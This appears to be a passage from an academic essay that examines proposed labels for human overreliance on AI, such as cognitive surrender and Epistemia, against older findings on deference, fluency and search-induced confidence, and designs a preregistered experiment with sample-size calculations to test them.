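5. Write down, before collecting data, which result would refute the claim.

Restating a claim without its new label is sometimes enough to show whether the label adds a testable prediction. Xu and colleagues argue that people stop checking fluent answers because those answers appeal to their wish to save effort and reach a definite conclusion. Without the label, this is the mental shortcut account, and the paper lists "severe automation bias" as part of the outcome.

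A prediction can also be testable without being new. Margondai and colleagues predict that people who lose a skill through AI use will relearn it faster than they first learned it. As they acknowledge, memory researchers have known since the 1880s that relearning is faster, so confirming the prediction would not favour the new theory over ordinary forgetting.

Researchers need to say in advance which result would refute a theory, because afterwards they can easily explain away almost any result. Shaw and Nave's prediction about time pressure failed, but a reader can't tell how much that should count against their theory unless someone decided this before the test.

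### Two names for one thing

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley described the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. The opposite mistake, the "jingle fallacy", is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. It is easy to commit the jingle fallacy with "overreliance", since some researchers use the word for following wrong advice and others for failing to check any advice.

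To guard against the jangle fallacy, psychologists look for discriminant validity. A measure has it if the scores do not track too closely the scores on measures of supposedly different things. Suppose a psychologist writes a questionnaire on "exam dread" and gives it to 300 pupils along with an existing questionnaire on test anxiety. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.80, which seems to leave room for a difference. But both questionnaires contain random error. If each has a reliability of 0.85, meaning that pupils' scores on two sittings would correlate at 0.85, the estimated correlation without the error is

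0.80 ÷ √(0.85 × 0.85) = 0.94.

Dread scores and anxiety scores therefore rank the pupils in almost the same order. The new questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted something the old one missed, such as which of two equally anxious pupils will stay home on the day of the exam.

Cognitive surrender, as Shaw and Nave measured it, fails this check. Their measure is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people gave as their own after consulting it. This is also the rate of commission errors, so the correlation between the two is 1 in any sample.

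Researchers would need a separate measure of whether people worked anything out. An experimenter could take the AI away and ask participants to solve the same puzzle with different numbers. Participants who had followed the AI's reasoning would apply it again, whether or not it was correct, while those who had only copied the answer would have no method to apply. Xu and colleagues suggest tracking pupil size and brain activity to measure effort separately from the outcome. They warn that eye movements alone are not enough, because people may scan busily when they are analyzing carefully or when they are confused.

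Judgment suspension, the measure that Marcoccia and colleagues used, is more clearly distinct. Someone who rejects an AI's answer can either decline to answer or give a different answer, and a count of commission errors doesn't distinguish between the two. But when AI was available, participants declined so rarely (1% to 8% of answers) that they hardly differed from one another in how often they did it. To compare declining with trust or other measures, researchers would need questions that people with AI decline more often.

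### Two older findings that explain part of the evidence

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions. It had no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The "ELIZA effect" now means the tendency to attribute understanding to a program because of the text it produces.

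The ELIZA effect already predicts part of the claim about Epistemia, that people will see a mind behind plausible text. It does not predict that they will accept false statements, since ELIZA offered hardly any facts to accept. To extend it to false statements, a researcher would have to link the impression of understanding to how much people check. For example, people who think a chatbot understands their question might check its answer less than people who expect the same accuracy but don't think it understands.

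In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on whether searching the internet inflates people's sense of what they know. In the basic design, some participants searched for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, and those who had searched rated themselves higher.

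The other experiments ruled out several simple explanations. The effect remained when both groups spent the same time on the same content. People who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered unrelated questions, so they were not just rating what they could look up. Searching did not make them more confident about everything, and their ratings rose even when the search found no answer.

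Later experiments support the finding. In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. Lew and Flanagin (2024) describe research in which people who had searched the web also rated their memory and intelligence higher.

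A related claim has less support. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that hard questions make people think of computers, based on how quickly participants named the colours of computer-related words. The *Google Effects on Memory* entry in FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed in 2018 (*p* = 0.45 with all the data). Sparrow objected that the new team had shown each word several times. A later attempt, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, also failed to confirm the result. These failures do not count against the 2015 experiments, which measured how people rated their own knowledge.

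Since search alone can inflate confidence, a rise in confidence among people with AI access is weak evidence for anything specific to AI. However, the search experiments measured confidence about topics people had not looked up, whereas the AI experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in the answers people had just given. Asking people how confident they are about a few unrelated topics at the end of an AI experiment would show whether the inflation spreads to those topics too.

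### Cognitive surrender

Without the label, the claim is that people who consult an AI adopt its answer without working one out themselves, and feel more confident in it whether or not it is right. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, reply that this is ordinary deference, like that of a patient who accepts a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers would probably produce the same results, but they did not test this.

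Jones and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advisers is the closest existing test. In the first conversation, participants who disagreed with the adviser adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%. A good record also helped only the AI. After four conversations in which the AI had always been right, participants adopted its next answer 90% of the time, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

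This apparently AI-specific effect may have occurred because the human advisers were less convincing. A typical AI message was about four times as long as a human one (237 characters compared with 56), and on 48% of trials the human advisers had to argue against their own first answer.

The experiment also contains a rough test of whether believing that an adviser is an AI makes people defer. The researchers never told participants what kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Those who made this mistake followed the adviser about as often (51%) as those who recognised a human (47%). With only 123 people, though, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

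Another of their experiments suggests that an available AI answer is often not enough to make people give up their own judgement. Participants had already answered the questions correctly and with great confidence. When "The LLM Assistant" stated a wrong answer without reasons, 17% adopted it, compared with 42% when the AI argued for the wrong answer in conversation. The reasons should have mattered less if people gave up their judgement as soon as an AI supplied an answer. The theory may apply better to questions on which people have no firm view.

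If people responded differently to an AI than to a person who gave the same answer in the same words and seemed equally accurate, that would show that cognitive surrender is distinct from ordinary deference.

### Epistemia

The behavioural part of this claim, stated without the label, is that people accept a statement because it is well worded, without asking whether it is true. Older research on fluency and confidence also predicts this, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues use that research to explain why people are susceptible.

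The accounts may predict different results when people get better evidence. In eyewitness research that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, people believed a very confident witness more than a cautious one, but began to discount the confidence once they learned that it was a poor guide to accuracy. This older research suggests that good wording should lose its influence after people see a source fail. If good wording takes the place of evaluation, however, it should keep much of its influence even then.

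Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that as models become more capable, people's sense of their reliability often grows faster than the models' capacity to justify it. If that capacity means accuracy, researchers can test the claim by showing people answers from successive models, asking how likely each answer is to be right, and subtracting each model's actual accuracy from the average estimate. Suppose the average estimate rises from 70% to 80% to 90% over three models, while accuracy rises from 60% to 75% to 90%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to zero, so the claim would be wrong for these models. If the capacity means something else, proponents of the claim need to explain how to measure it.

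No finding about users could refute the version of Epistemia that concerns only the models' architecture.

### System 0 and illusions of understanding

In 2024 Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues proposed the term "System 0" for AI that selects and arranges information before a person's intuition or deliberation begins. One example is the AI summary above search results, which affects what people know about a topic before they judge any source. An experiment in which people choose whether to consult a chatbot would not measure this kind of influence.

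Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, who include Chiriatti, claim that System 0 predicts effects that last after people stop using the AI. They cite a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI and kept making the same biased decisions without it. They argue that cognitive surrender can't easily explain this lasting bias, because the surrender ends when the consultation does.

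Ordinary learning can also explain why the bias persists without the AI. A trainee who studies a biased textbook will still make biased diagnoses after closing it. The experiment also doesn't fit System 0 well, because the theory concerns AI that people use habitually and that adapts to them, and a simulated task gives little chance for habits or adaptation to develop. A better test would follow people for months, giving some a personalised assistant and others the same suggestions on a printed sheet, and then take both away. System 0 predicts that the bias will last longer in those who used the assistant.

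System 0 is also hard to refute because its proponents treat it as a matter of degree. If an effect does not appear, they can reply that the person had not yet integrated the AI deeply enough. They would need to specify in advance how much use is enough.

"Illusions of understanding" comes from a 2024 article by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett about scientists who use AI. They describe three illusions:

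- Scientists believe that they understand something more deeply than they do.
- They believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
- They believe that AI tools have no standpoint, or represent every standpoint.

Psychologists have studied the illusion of deep understanding since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, explain them in writing, and then rate their understanding again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain. The same procedure could test the new claim by comparing scientists who analysed data with AI with scientists who used ordinary statistical software. Messeri and Crockett's account suggests that ratings would fall more in the AI group.

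The illusion about hypotheses concerns a whole field. Every scientist could check the AI's work carefully, and the field could still neglect questions that AI handles badly. An experiment on individual overreliance could not detect this neglect, but researchers could look for it by comparing the range of topics in fields that adopted AI early with the range in fields that adopted it late.

### Labels that do not predict behaviour

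Some claims made under these labels are about what is wrong with relying on AI, or how to classify that reliance, rather than what people will do. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues use "cognitive colonization" to mean that outside interests become part of how a person thinks. They give three descriptive conditions, all of which researchers can investigate: outsiders set the direction of the AI's influence, the person adopts the results as their own, and the person can't see the influence. The remaining condition, which they call normative, is that the person would not endorse the influence if they reflected on it. Researchers could use a survey to find out whether people would endorse it, but not why it would be wrong to influence them against their considered wishes.

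Other disputes are purely conceptual. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that AI can't be both a system of the mind and something to which the mind surrenders, because nobody surrenders to themselves. Shaw and Nave could answer by calling AI an outside source instead of a third system, without changing their predictions about puzzles.

A claim that predicts nothing can still be useful. The principle of informed consent sets out what a hospital owes its patients and gives researchers a reason to measure whether patients understand an operation before they agree to it, even though it doesn't predict how many will read a consent form. The concern about warrant behind Epistemia could be useful in the same way. Hospital staff who accepted it would want to know what share of the statements in the hospital's records someone had checked, even if every statement were correct.

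People can criticise such a claim by finding cases where it leads to a bad judgement, but a behavioural experiment neither supports nor refutes it. The two kinds of claim need separate defences. High rates of following wrong advice do not prove that accepting correct advice without checking it is harmful. If a prediction fails, an argument for the value of checking does not make it correct.

### A deciding experiment

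One experiment could test the behavioural claims of both main labels. Participants get a difficult question with a known answer, such as a detail from a film. They can decline to answer, and the payments are the same as in the film experiments. Before answering, they type the question into a box and receive a wrong answer. The experimenter uses the same wrong answer for everyone but varies three things at random:

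- **Source:** The answer comes from a chatbot, a named person or a page of search results.
- **Wording:** The text is either fluent or halting. Both versions make the same claims at the same length and express no doubt, but the halting one has clumsy, broken sentences.
- **Track record:** Half the participants first see five other questions with the source's answers, all wrong, next to the correct ones. The rest see those questions with only the correct answers.

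This makes 12 groups. Another group receives no advice, to show how many people decline without it. Everyone who gets advice types the question, because Eliseev and Marsh found that searching by itself raises confidence. All participants can open a web search, and software records whether they do. Each person gets wrong advice on only one question, so nobody can learn from an earlier mistake.

The named person has to seem as reliable as the chatbot. In a pilot study, the experimenter could describe the person in several ways, for example as a film student or an archivist, and choose the description that leads people to expect the person to be right about as often as the chatbot. The search results should be matched to the chatbot in the same way.

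The table shows how many people would decline if each account were correct. "Few" means close to the rates in the film experiments when AI was available, "many" means close to the rate in the group without advice, and "some" means a rate between the two. The trust, shortcut and Epistemia columns apply to all three sources.

| Track record and wording | Miscalibrated trust | Mental shortcut | Epistemia | Cognitive surrender: chatbot | Cognitive surrender: named person |
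|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, fluent | Few | Few | Few | Few | Some |
| Unseen, halting | Some | Few | Some | Some | Many |
| Five failures, fluent | Many | Few | Few | Some | Many |
| Five failures, halting | Many | Few | Many | Many | Many |

On the trust account, people who know nothing else about a source may treat good wording as a sign of competence, but five failures are much better evidence of its competence. Ordinary advice-taking leads to the same predictions. On the shortcut account, people accept whatever answer they are shown. The predictions in the Epistemia column rest on the assumption that good wording still influences people after the failures.

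The columns for cognitive surrender follow from Shaw and Nave's description of their theory. They expect feedback to weaken surrender without removing it, and they say that awkward output can prompt people to deliberate. Their theory is less clear about search results. They define System 3 as automated, data-driven reasoning by algorithms, and their examples include recommender systems. If a search engine counts as System 3, its results should have the same effect as the chatbot; otherwise, they should have the same effect as the named person. The researchers would have to decide whether it counts before seeing the data.

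The effort account and the trust account make different predictions about what people will do after seeing five failures. The effort account predicts that they will use the web search when the likely gain is worth the effort, and so give more right answers instead of declining to answer. The divided-attention account makes no prediction here because participants have no second task.

#### How many people it needs

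The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 10% of people decline when the chatbot advises them and 20% when the named person does. The usual standards are a two-sided test at the 5% level, which contributes the 1.96 below, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which contributes the 0.84. The number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196,

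or about 200. Thirteen groups of 200 make 2,600 people, fewer than the 3,132 in the film experiments. Smaller differences need many more. To distinguish 10% from 15%, each group would need about 680 people.

The test of Epistemia needs more data because it compares two differences. Suppose halting wording raises the share of people who decline from 10% to 20% when they haven't seen the record, but has no effect after five failures, when 40% decline with either wording. Detecting that change in the effect of wording takes about 570 people for each combination of wording and record. The experiment would have 600, in three groups of 200, one for each source. Combining the groups makes sense only if wording has a similar effect for all three sources.

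#### What would refute each account

The researchers could commit themselves to these rules before starting:

- Cognitive surrender fails in this setting if the fluent chatbot with an unseen record has no advantage of 10 points or more over the named person. If about 10% of people decline in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference will extend about 6 points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out such an advantage.
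- The behavioural version of Epistemia fails if wording makes no difference, or if it makes a difference only until people see the source fail.
- The trust account fails if people who have seen five failures say that they expect the source to be wrong but follow it as often as before.

A statistically nonsignificant result alone would not refute any of these accounts, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The confidence interval would also have to exclude any effect large enough to matter.

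#### A second test, with correct advice

An experiment that gives only wrong advice can't test the claim that Epistemia persists when a tool is accurate. To test it, the experimenter should give correct advice and measure whether people check it. The accuracy of their answers wouldn't show this, because someone who copies a correct answer scores as well as someone who verifies it.

Participants would first see a chatbot's record on 20 questions. Half would see a record with 19 correct answers, and the rest would see one with 12. The chatbot would then give everyone one correct answer, worded either fluently or haltingly. Before responding, participants could pay 3 cents to see a reliable source. A wrong response would cost them 20 cents. After the better record, the expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 20 = 1 cent, so people should not pay to check. After the worse record, it is 0.40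 × 20 = 8 cents, so they should.

The trust and cost accounts predict that people will check much more often after seeing the worse record, and that the wording will matter little because the record is better evidence. If few people check after the worse record, that is complacency, whatever the wording. Epistemia adds something to these explanations only if fluent wording reduces checking even among people who know that the chatbot got eight of 20 questions wrong.

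This test needs larger groups if about half the participants check. Distinguishing a 45% checking rate from a 55% rate takes about 390 people per group, or 1,560 across all four groups.

If people rarely check an AI tool's output after seeing the better track record, they are following the policy that gives the best results. The checking rate can't show whether they lose anything else by checking so rarely.
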